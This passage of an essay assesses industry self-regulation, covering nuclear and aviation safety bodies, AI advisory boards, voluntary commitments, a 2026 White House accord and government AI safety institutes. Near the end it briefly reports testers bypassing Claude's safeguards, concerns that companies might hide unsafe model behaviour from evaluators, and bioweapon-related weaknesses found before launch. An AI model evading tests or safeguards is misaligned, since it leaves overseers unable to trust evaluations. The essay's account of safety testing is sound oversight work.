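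Besides embarrassment, executives faced financial and legal pressure. The industry's mutual insurer considered the institute's grades when it set premiums, so a bad grade could be expensive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could also close a plant, and in 1987 it shut Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. The institute had criticised the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, for years with little effect. After the shutdown, the institute told the company's directors how badly their managers had failed, and the most senior executives soon left. So pressure from fellow executives worked on Philadelphia Electric only after the regulator had acted.

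The nuclear industry's safety record improved greatly. In 1980 a typical American reactor shut itself down automatically about seven times a year, often because equipment had failed or an operator had made a mistake. By the late 1990s this happened less than once a year. Reactors also produced about 88% of their maximum output in 2000, up from 56% in 1980. Output is only an indirect measure of safety, but it is relevant because plants that break down often are rarely safe.

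It is hard to tell how much of this the institute achieved. The NRC also imposed many new rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained 20 years of experience, and competition in electricity markets made idle days more expensive in the 1990s. There are no non-members to compare with the institute's members. Rees's study is much more useful for explaining how the institute could have changed behaviour than for estimating by how much.

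Critics also thought the regulator relied too heavily on the industry. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quoted an NRC official who had complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The institute keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages frankness but means the public has to trust its judgement. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered damage that both the institute and the NRC had missed. Acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

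Power companies could also help one another more easily than AI companies can. In the 1980s most American utilities were regional monopolies, so a utility in Virginia would lose no customers by showing one in Ohio how to run a reactor. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would learn things that would greatly help OpenAI compete with it.

### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, in which 841 people died. A White House commission then called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. Many people scoffed at the target, according to AviationPros' *U.S. on Pace to Cut Accidents by 80%* (2006), and few agreed on priorities or who should pay.

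The Commercial Aviation Safety Team adopted the target in 1997. Its members included the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, Boeing, Airbus, the airlines' trade association, and unions of pilots and air traffic controllers. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described the work in AeroSafety World (2007). One chair came from government and one from industry, and each organisation sent somebody senior enough to commit it to action. Members could speak in confidence, and nobody could pass on sensitive data without the owner's permission.

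The team began with the types of accident that killed the most people. In one type, the crew flies a sound aircraft into the ground. Analysts reconstructed ten well-documented examples step by step and listed everything that had gone wrong. They then proposed 106 remedies and scored each for effectiveness. A study of accidents during approach and landing produced another 192. A separate group assessed whether each remedy was technically possible, affordable, quick enough and acceptable to the public. It reduced almost 300 ideas to 13 projects, each with a cost, a timetable and someone responsible.

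In aviation, improving safety was mostly good for profits too. The team expected its programme to cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and to save more than $670 million in accident costs every year. The unions had an even more direct interest in safety, since crashes that kill passengers usually kill the pilots too.

By most accounts the team narrowly missed its target, but the figures measure different things:

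- The fatal accident rate fell by about 65% between September 1997 and September 2007, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Fatal Airplane Crashes Drop 65 Percent* (2007).
- AeroSafety World gave a fall of 73%, which came from the team's own model. Analysts weighted past accidents by severity and estimated how much of that risk the completed projects would remove.
- FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* gives a fall of 83% in fatality risk between 1998 and 2008.

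The model's figure is the least convincing evidence of success, because the team was estimating the value of its own projects.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team started after an alarming run of crashes, and luck alone can produce a big fall in rare events. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, counted an average of six fatal commercial accidents a year in 1994–96. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, there would still be about a 6% chance of two or fewer in any given year. But the chance of six or fewer in three years, when 18 would be expected, is only about one in a thousand. A sustained fall of two-thirds is therefore very unlikely to be luck, and this one lasted. The team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) puts the total risk for those 23 years at 13.9 "full planeload equivalents", a measure that counts a crash killing half the people on board as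 half a planeload. That is about 0.6 of a planeload a year for the whole country.

The FAA itself attributes the improvement to the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The credit is hard to divide. For example, a manufacturer invented the warning systems that alert pilots to nearby terrain, the team promoted them, and the FAA made them compulsory in 2000. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that no aircraft with a working system of this kind had ever flown into the ground by accident. GAO also warned that fatal accidents were too rare to show whether any single measure worked, and found that only one of the five groups then implementing remedies had devised another way to tell. The team probably got its members to act sooner and on the right problems, but nobody can say what share of the 65% this explains.

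Shared data prevents accidents only if somebody acts on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records showing that planes and helicopters had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in about three years.

### What separated success from failure

Little was at least as eminent as Berg, and the tobacco companies spent heavily on science, so neither eminence nor money explains why the results differed. The table compares the initiatives on conditions that seem more important.

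| | Tobacco committee | Asilomar | Nuclear institute | Aviation team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an honest finding on members | Could ruin their business | Delayed their experiments | Cost money but protected the whole industry | Cost less than the crashes it prevented |
| Outsider with power over members | None until the courts acted | NIH, through its grants | NRC and the insurer | FAA |
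| Who saw the key evidence | Companies only | Any scientist | Institute and company executives | Companies, unions and regulator |
| Test of success | None | Precautions for each type of experiment | Grades and operating records | 80% fall in ten years |
| Usual verdict now | Fraud | Admired, but too narrow | Success, though secretive | Success, with shared credit |

The members' interests probably mattered most. Airlines and nuclear companies could address safety problems and stay in business, while cigarette companies had little to gain from finding them. An initiative needs far more outside control if the truth would badly hurt its members than if they would profit from it.

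But a shared interest isn't enough. Responsible Care's members shared an interest in repairing their industry's reputation, but each saved money by leaving the effort to others. The nuclear institute had the same problem with Philadelphia Electric until the NRC shut down the company's Peach Bottom plant.

Secrecy is harder to judge because it appears in both the best and the worst cases. Tobacco companies kept evidence from everyone who might have acted on it. Airlines shared their data in confidence with a regulator that could impose rules and with unions whose members' lives were at stake. Confidentiality seems tolerable when the information is shared with people who have power and whose interests differ from the industry's, and dangerous otherwise.

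A definite target also makes failure visible. Newspapers could report in 2007 that aviation had missed its goal, but nobody could show that the tobacco committee had failed to do enough research. It would be just as hard to show that an AI initiative had failed if it promised to "advance the science of safety." However, aviation had decades of crashes to count, and an AI body that wanted a numerical target would first have to persuade companies to report incidents consistently.

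### The danger of choosing famous cases

People remember these initiatives because they turned out unusually well or badly, which makes it easy to find patterns that mean nothing. The four differ in dozens of ways. Suppose a writer considers 20 features that are all irrelevant, independent of one another and as likely to be present as absent. The chance that any one of them is present in the three better cases and absent from the tobacco committee is 1 in 16. The chance that at least one of the 20 fits this pattern is

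1 − (15/16)²⁰ ≈ 0.72.

A neat explanation of four cases is therefore weak evidence by itself. The conditions in the table are more believable than most because they are consistent with the theory of biased advice and the chemical industry's statistics, but neither tested these particular conditions.

In 2005, Japan's nuclear industry set up a peer-review body modelled on the American institute. It didn't prevent the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which a parliamentary inquiry blamed on collusion between the plant's owner, the government and the regulators. This fits the idea that peer pressure needs a strong regulator behind it, although the earthquake and tsunami were far worse than anything an American plant has faced.

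Boeing was a founding participant in the American aviation safety team's work, and the FAA trusted the company enough to let its employees do much of the agency's work of certifying new aircraft. Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the company had failed to tell the FAA important facts about the software that forced their noses down. Boeing had cooperated well in studying past crashes across the industry, but it was much less open when a frank answer could have delayed its own newest product. An AI company is in the same position when a government tester is evaluating its next model.

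## AI executives on advisory boards, in coalitions and on joint statements

The AI safety initiatives that company leaders have joined are much younger than the aviation and nuclear ones, and none was backed by a regulator that could shut down a member's operations. But several have already ended, and most have published enough to suggest whether the leaders' involvement led anyone to act or only drew attention. Attention has some value, since ministers can't deal with a danger they haven't heard of. But it is easy to overrate because newspapers often write more about a famous executive joining an initiative than about what the initiative does afterwards.

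### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016 to work out good practice with academics and campaign groups. Its first co-chairs were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's DeepMind. Apple joined a few months later, and by 2024 the Partnership had 126 partner organisations in 16 countries.

The Partnership on AI has mostly produced guidance. In 2019 it published an unusually blunt report on software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and warned judges against relying on it to jail people. But the courts bought most of this software from specialist firms, not from the Partnership's founders. The guidance it wrote for its own large members, on AI-generated media and on releasing powerful models, was voluntary. Its most lasting product may be the AI Incident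 Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm. The database became a separate nonprofit in 2022.

Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It complained that civil society's role was shrinking and said it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. The Partnership also didn't support Access Now's call for an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance.

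In the Partnership's defense, Access Now probably expected a discussion forum to behave like a regulator, and companies would probably have left a coalition that tried to ban their products. But that means the Partnership couldn't make its members do anything expensive. Three founding members had just moved in Access Now's direction. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of the technology to American police. Public anger is a much likelier explanation for these decisions than the Partnership's four years of meetings.

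The Partnership has outlived most of the initiatives that followed it, perhaps partly because it requires so little of member companies. At the end of 2025, an Apple executive chaired its board, which also had directors from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, universities, foundations and the American Civil Liberties Union.

### Google's ethics council

Most of these initiatives use an executive's name to make a public body look important. Google tried the reverse in March 2019, when it invited eight outsiders to join an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, including the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the former diplomat William Burns. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss difficult uses of AI, such as facial recognition. It could advise Google but couldn't stop a project.

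More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove another member, Kay Coles James, who ran the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They cited her views on transgender rights, immigration and climate change. Others criticised the choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Google had wanted a range of political opinion, a reasonable aim for a body advising a company whose products so many people use. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, soon resigned, and on 4 April Google dissolved the council, nine days after announcing it.

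The council never met, so its members' names drew attention but had no other effect. The episode therefore provides little evidence about whether such a council could have improved Google's decisions. It suggests that a body with no powers and no record depends almost entirely on its members' reputations, so a dispute about one member can destroy it. An AI safety institute with years of published tests could probably survive a similar dispute.

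### The EU's expert group and the charge of ethics washing

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI, including staff from Google, IBM, SAP and Bosch. Its chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former president of Nokia. The group had to write ethics guidelines and recommend policies.

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, attacked the guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* when they came out in April 2019. He and a colleague had drafted "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and government scoring of citizens. According to Metzinger, Ala-Pietilä asked him to drop the word "non-negotiable", and many industry members then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The published guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger counted only four ethicists among the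 52 members and called the outcome ethics washing, by which he meant that industry used a debate about ethics to look responsible and to delay or replace binding law.

His account is valuable because he identifies specific changes to a text and who asked for them, which most critics of company influence cannot do. It is still the account of one participant, who had lost the argument. He found the guidelines vague but thought they were the best in the world at the time.

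The EU went on to legislate, even if industry had hoped the guidelines would replace a law. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, soon to become Commission president, promised to propose AI legislation. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, refers to the expert group's seven ethical principles. It also bans some kinds of social scoring, a practice Metzinger had wanted to rule out. The group itself had recommended such a ban in a second report in June 2019. The Act doesn't cover military uses, so it doesn't include the red line on weapons that Metzinger wanted.

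The European group therefore has a better claim to have produced action than most boards that include executives. But lawmakers could take up its ideas because the EU had the power to legislate and wanted to use it, not because someone from Google had helped write them. Company members may still have weakened the text lawmakers started from, as Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared would happen in America.

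### The 2023 statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not sign, and Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, thought such fears were exaggerated.

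A lab head who warns of extinction in a separate statement may worry about looking reckless or losing customers to a calmer rival. A joint statement can ease that worry, because when three rivals sign together, none of them stands out. Having independent scientists among the signatories also made the warning harder to dismiss as advertising.

Critics usually said that talk of extinction distracted politicians from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and fraud. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, replied that society could deal with both kinds of risk at once. This is true in principle, though ministers have limited time. A more serious problem is that the signatories promised nothing. Six days before the statement, Altman had said OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, although he withdrew the remark two days later.

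In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign it. Elon Musk did, but he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks earlier. No leading lab is known to have paused because of the letter. The heads of the three labs thus declined to sign the letter that would have delayed their work, but signed the May statement, which didn't ask for any delay. They may have had good reasons, since a pause observed by only some labs would help the others, but we can't infer from their signatures on the May statement how much they would give up for safety.

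The May statement reached politicians. Von der Leyen quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament that September. Eight days after it was published, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the UK would host the first global summit on AI safety, and in November Britain turned its AI taskforce into the world's first AI safety institute. But Britain had already set aside £100 million for the taskforce in April, and Sunak had already met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May. The statement may have made it easier for him to justify a summit he was already considering. Of all these initiatives, it has the best claim to have helped bring about government action.

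### The homeland security board

In April 2024, the Biden administration announced a 22-member Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. No other American AI safety body has had so many famous executives at once.

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| Technology companies (10) | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Shantanu Narayen (Adobe), Sundar Pichai (Alphabet), Chuck Robbins (Cisco), Adam Selipsky (Amazon Web Services), Lisa Su (AMD) |
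| Other companies (3) | Ed Bastian (Delta Air Lines), Vicki Hollub (Occidental Petroleum), Kathy Warden (Northrop Grumman) |
| Researchers and campaigners (6) | Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence), Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology), Damon Hewitt (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford), Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings), Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights) |
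| Government (3) | Bruce Harrell (mayor of Seattle), Wes Moore (governor of Maryland), Arati Prabhakar (White House science office) |

The board's task was narrower than its name implied. Morris reported that it would advise the Department of Homeland Security on using AI safely in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport, and on protecting that infrastructure from AI-driven attacks. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas chaired the board and planned to hold its first meeting in May, then meet quarterly.

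Critics noticed that 13 of the 22 members ran companies or large parts of them, and that several would be advising on products they sold. Mayorkas defended the choice by saying he wanted practical solutions from people who built and used the technology. He deliberately left out social media companies, which explains Zuckerberg's absence. The membership was more balanced than the number of executives suggests, because an airline that buys AI and a lab that sells it would probably disagree about who should pay when it fails. By Krishna and Morgan's reasoning, that disagreement makes their combined advice more useful.

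The department published the board's main product, the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, on 14 November 2024. It divided responsibilities among five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector. Under the framework, for example, developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks. Cloud providers should vet their suppliers and watch for suspicious activity. An operator choosing an AI system for a water plant might use the framework to learn what to expect from the seller.

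The framework was entirely voluntary and came out nine days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order behind the board, and the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees that week. The board had lasted less than nine months, and companies had about ten weeks to adopt the framework before the order was revoked. It is very hard to find anything a company did differently because of the framework.

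The members' fame attracted wide coverage in April, but it didn't stop a new president from being able to abolish the board in January without asking Congress and with no obvious political backlash. The executives also lost nothing when the board ended, and two of them, Huang and Su, now sit on Trump's science council. If the board had been doing something their companies needed, they would have had a reason to fight for it.

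### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, helping people identify AI-generated content and reporting publicly on what the companies' models could and couldn't do.

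In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani checked how well companies had kept these promises. They broke each commitment into specific criteria and scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was only slightly over 50%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. Wang and her co-authors could only count what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent security could have scored badly because it said little about it for fear of helping thieves. They argue that companies should publish evidence that outsiders can verify. The commitments were also vague in places, so a company and a critic could disagree in good faith about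 whether it had kept one.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the commitments changed anything, because some companies were already testing their models and paying outsiders to find security flaws before July 2023. To measure the effect, researchers would need to score the same companies on the same criteria before they signed, or compare them with similar companies that didn't sign. The study does show that many signatories hadn't demonstrated that they were keeping their word, which is a useful warning about future pledges.

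The Biden administration presented the commitments as a step towards binding rules. In October 2023 it issued an executive order that, as Morris reported, required companies to notify the government when they developed a system that could pose a serious risk to national security. Unlike the companies' July commitments, this requirement was legally binding, but Trump revoked the order in 2025. The companies had said they intended the voluntary commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues, so in theory they still apply, but nobody in government enforces or scores them.

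### The accord of September 2026

Three years later, after months of alarming incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, the White House and AI companies reached a new accord. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump signed it alongside Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Amodei and Brockman had also represented their companies at the White House in July 2023. Microsoft and Amazon signed the earlier commitments but not the accord.

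Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers in the accord. The first is a set of "robust internal controls" that track what a company's models can do and whether they behave as intended. Company staff monitor these controls, an external auditor assesses whether they work, and a committee of the company's board evaluates the reports from both. This is more specific than the 2023 commitments, because it is clear whether a company has an auditor. It also resembles how companies check their financial accounts, except that a listed company breaks the law if it publishes false accounts.

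Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told NPR that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that the public could put so much faith in "self-policing". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs would reduce the risks. NPR also noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had previously promised to.

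Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over them. In early October he named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. One of the vice chairs, Scott Kupor, had been a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm co-founded by Marc Andreessen of the science council. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force had no statutory authority. In mid-October it told labs to report rogue behaviour by their models, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, but it had no legal penalty of its own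 for labs that did not.

On 8 November ABC News reported that the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor whether companies were carrying out the accord. It gave its first substantive answer on 3 December, when the task force met the six companies and agreed dates. The table combines Stan's account with the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

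| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How much power the team has over a launch |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | How long the timetable may be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict the standards must be |
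| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance | What happens if it doesn't meet or finds a failure |

The dates are an improvement, since anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor. But companies mostly have to set up procedures, as chemical companies did under Responsible Care, and they can do that without making their models any safer. Officials also haven't fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. An auditor can't say what counts as failing until they do.

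By early December the accord had produced a task force, a meeting and a timetable, but none of the deadlines had passed, so it is too early to call it empty. The best evidence that it works would be a company delaying a model, preferably in public, because an auditor found a serious fault.

Ethics washing is a more immediate concern here than it was in Europe. The accord could become the draft of a future law, since it includes the statement that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." But Duball describes it as a stopgap while Trump still opposes federal legislation, and on the day of the signing Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technological progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. The accord could help the companies avoid a law even if they didn't sign it for that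 reason.

### The president's science council

The same administration has asked a body with several AI executives to report on AI's risks. The 13 people on the White House's list for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology are:

- **Technology executives and founders:** Sergey Brin (Google), Safra Catz and Larry Ellison (Oracle), Michael Dell (Dell), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta).
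- **Investors and other founders:** Marc Andreessen, Fred Ehrsam and David Friedberg.
- **Energy entrepreneurs:** Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard, whose companies are developing nuclear fission and fusion plants.
- **An academic:** John Martinis, a physicist who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize for work that led to quantum computers.

*Trump's New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires* (Mervis, 2026) contrasts the panel with Joe Biden's council, where two-thirds of the 30 members belonged to the national academies of science, engineering and medicine. None of the members Trump has appointed so far is best known for work on AI safety, though he may still appoint up to 11 more people. *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026) notes that Musk and Altman weren't on the list, and neither was Amodei.

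The absence of OpenAI and Anthropic reduces some conflicts of interest but also leaves out people who know how the most advanced models fail. Many of the remaining members don't build frontier models but would still gain from fast growth in AI. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips, Oracle and Dell supply data centres, and the energy companies hope to power them. The usual argument for tolerating such conflicts is that the body needs insiders' knowledge. That argument is strongest for Brin and Zuckerberg, whose companies build frontier models, and much weaker for a chip seller.

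Most of the council's members probably have similar views on whether the government should slow AI down, although some of their interests conflict. For example, a chip company might welcome rules that its customers dislike. The administration could make the council more balanced by adding people who evaluate AI models for a living.

The council has done too little work to judge yet. The task force requested the risk report in October, and AIP's *THE WEEK OF NOV 2, 2026* (2026) listed the council's first meeting as still to come, more than seven months after the first appointments. One test of the report will be whether it recommends anything that would cost its authors money.

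### The antitrust lawsuit

Speaking together can also be legally risky. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development so that safety work could catch up. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

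The plaintiffs argue that the leaders agreed to make AI progress slower than competition would have made it, leaving subscribers with worse products for their money. They trace the plan to a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

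American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so the plaintiffs first have to show that there was an agreement. Four executives who praise the same idea on the same day haven't necessarily made one. The Supreme Court held in 2007, in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough without facts suggesting an agreement. The companies can also argue that each had its own reasons to slow down. When OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns, for instance, the Hugging Face break-in had already given it reason enough to be cautious without a rival's essay.

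An agreement between AI labs might violate antitrust law even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the claim that competition itself was too dangerous and said such arguments should be made to Congress. AI labs that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would face much the same objection, though a court might treat a shared technical safety standard more leniently than a limit on progress.

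If a court found that a slowdown had made subscriptions worth $1 a month less to 20 million people for a year, the damages would be $240 million, which antitrust law would triple to $720 million. Even if the companies win, they will have paid lawyers and may have had to hand over private messages. The threat of a lawsuit could deter leaders from signing statements that commit them to something, but not from signing vague ones. Huang's remark at the accord's launch that AI developers were "moving together as one" presumably doesn't help the companies' defence, although Nvidia isn't a defendant.

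The companies' simplest defence against the lawsuit is that they agreed on nothing, which would mean the four leaders' support for slowing down was an opinion and not a commitment. If the leaders did commit to slowing down, their words had more force than critics of such statements usually assume, but the plaintiffs have a better case.

In his essay, Amodei anticipated the legal problem and suggested that the government should mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them. An official's presence wouldn't be enough, since the Supreme Court decided in 1940 that oil companies couldn't excuse price-fixing by showing that officials knew and approved of it. Congress could pass an exemption. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, but its answer wouldn't stop subscribers from suing.

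## AI company researchers in government safety institutes

Researchers who join a government safety institute usually have to resign from their companies, unlike executives who sign an accord or join a council. They then do much of the testing that signatories and council members only discuss. Britain and the United States announced their institutes in the same week of November 2023 and recruited from the same few companies, so comparing the two comes closest to testing the effect of hiring insiders. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding flaws in their newest models, while the American institute lost its permanent director and almost stopped publishing. Hiring company researchers can't alone explain the difference, since both institutes did it.

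### The people who built the British institute

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak's government appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce that became the institute. Hogarth had invested in dozens of AI start-ups, and two months earlier he had written an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". The government announced that he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT) or tools for making such models safe. Including the safety tools was sensible because a testing institute's choices could enrich their suppliers. But the agreement didn't cover every investment that gains when the AI industry grows, and Hogarth remained a partner in a venture capital firm.

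Selling shares in a leading lab in 2023 meant giving up a large gain. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion that spring and at hundreds of billions of dollars by early 2026. But nobody could be sure of that rise in advance, and the strength of the signal sent by selling depends on how much the seller expected to lose at the time.

Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2018 he co-wrote *AI Safety via Debate* with Paul Christiano, who later became head of AI safety at the American institute, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. All three were at OpenAI at the time. *AI Safety via Debate* proposed having AI systems argue with each other so that a human judge can spot errors. So senior staff at both institutes had once been close colleagues of the chief executive of a company whose models the institutes test. This doesn't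 show that any of them has done another a favour, but it is the kind of tie that Kwak worried about in banking, and officials can't remove it as they can remove a financial interest by selling shares.

Jade Leung moved from OpenAI's governance team to become the institute's chief technology officer, and later also became the prime minister's AI adviser. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She is now the institute's vice-chair, a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and a part-time fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The announcement praised her work in government at length and didn't mention OpenAI, so British ministers apparently saw no need to defend her old job.

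The institute also drew on people from outside AI companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. Someone with that background could question a lab researcher's assumptions about security and would know how to get a warning to the right part of government.

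### What the British institute could test

Sunak's officials had to negotiate for access to models before they could test anything. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed in 2023 to give the government early access, without settling what access meant. Officials then asked for the models' weights. The labs refused because a government's copies could leak and other governments would want copies too. Officials soon found that they could run their planned tests through an ordinary chat interface, and some privately admitted that asking for the weights had been a mistake.

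An experienced lab researcher could probably have told them so beforehand, which is a small point in favour of hiring insiders. But the episode also taught officials to avoid upsetting the labs, which could make testers timid. Irving told TIME that the institute wanted "to preserve our relationships with labs" and that this was hard to avoid in a voluntary system. He also said it would ask for model weights again, "more intensely", if its work required them.

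The two sides reached a compromise on secrecy. Some researchers worried that companies watching the tests might adjust their models to hide unsafe behaviour, so the companies agreed not to log the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. The testers agreed not to type classified information into the companies' systems. They could still learn a lot by asking about similar but harmless subjects, since a model that can plan advanced experiments on a harmless virus can probably do so for a dangerous one.

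By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their release. When it and its US counterpart tested a version of Anthropic's Claude, its staff could routinely get around the model's safeguards. This is better evidence of independence than a finding that a model is powerful, because a company can advertise a powerful model but gains nothing from a report of weak safeguards. But the institute, citing security and intellectual property, often kept its results private and didn't disclose whether companies had acted on them, so outsiders can't tell whether the published findings are typical.

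The institute also publishes research not tied to a particular model's launch. In one study, it found that extra training in political persuasion made language models up to 51% more persuasive on political issues, but also systematically less accurate. Campaigners and companies might both like a more persuasive chatbot, so it was useful for a public body to measure the loss of accuracy.

Its testers have reportedly also found several serious weaknesses that could have helped people develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launching the model. This is better evidence of effectiveness than a published study, because a company changed its product. The case suggests that a body with no power over the labs can still get dangerous faults fixed, though it doesn't show what a company would do if a fix meant a long delay.

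Transformer found another sign of the British institute's usefulness in the documents that companies publish with new models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's documents for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found, and none that the American one had. The companies chose what to include, so American testers may have reported problems that never became public. But the British findings are believable, because a developer has little reason to invent flaws in its own product.

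### Paul Christiano and the American institute

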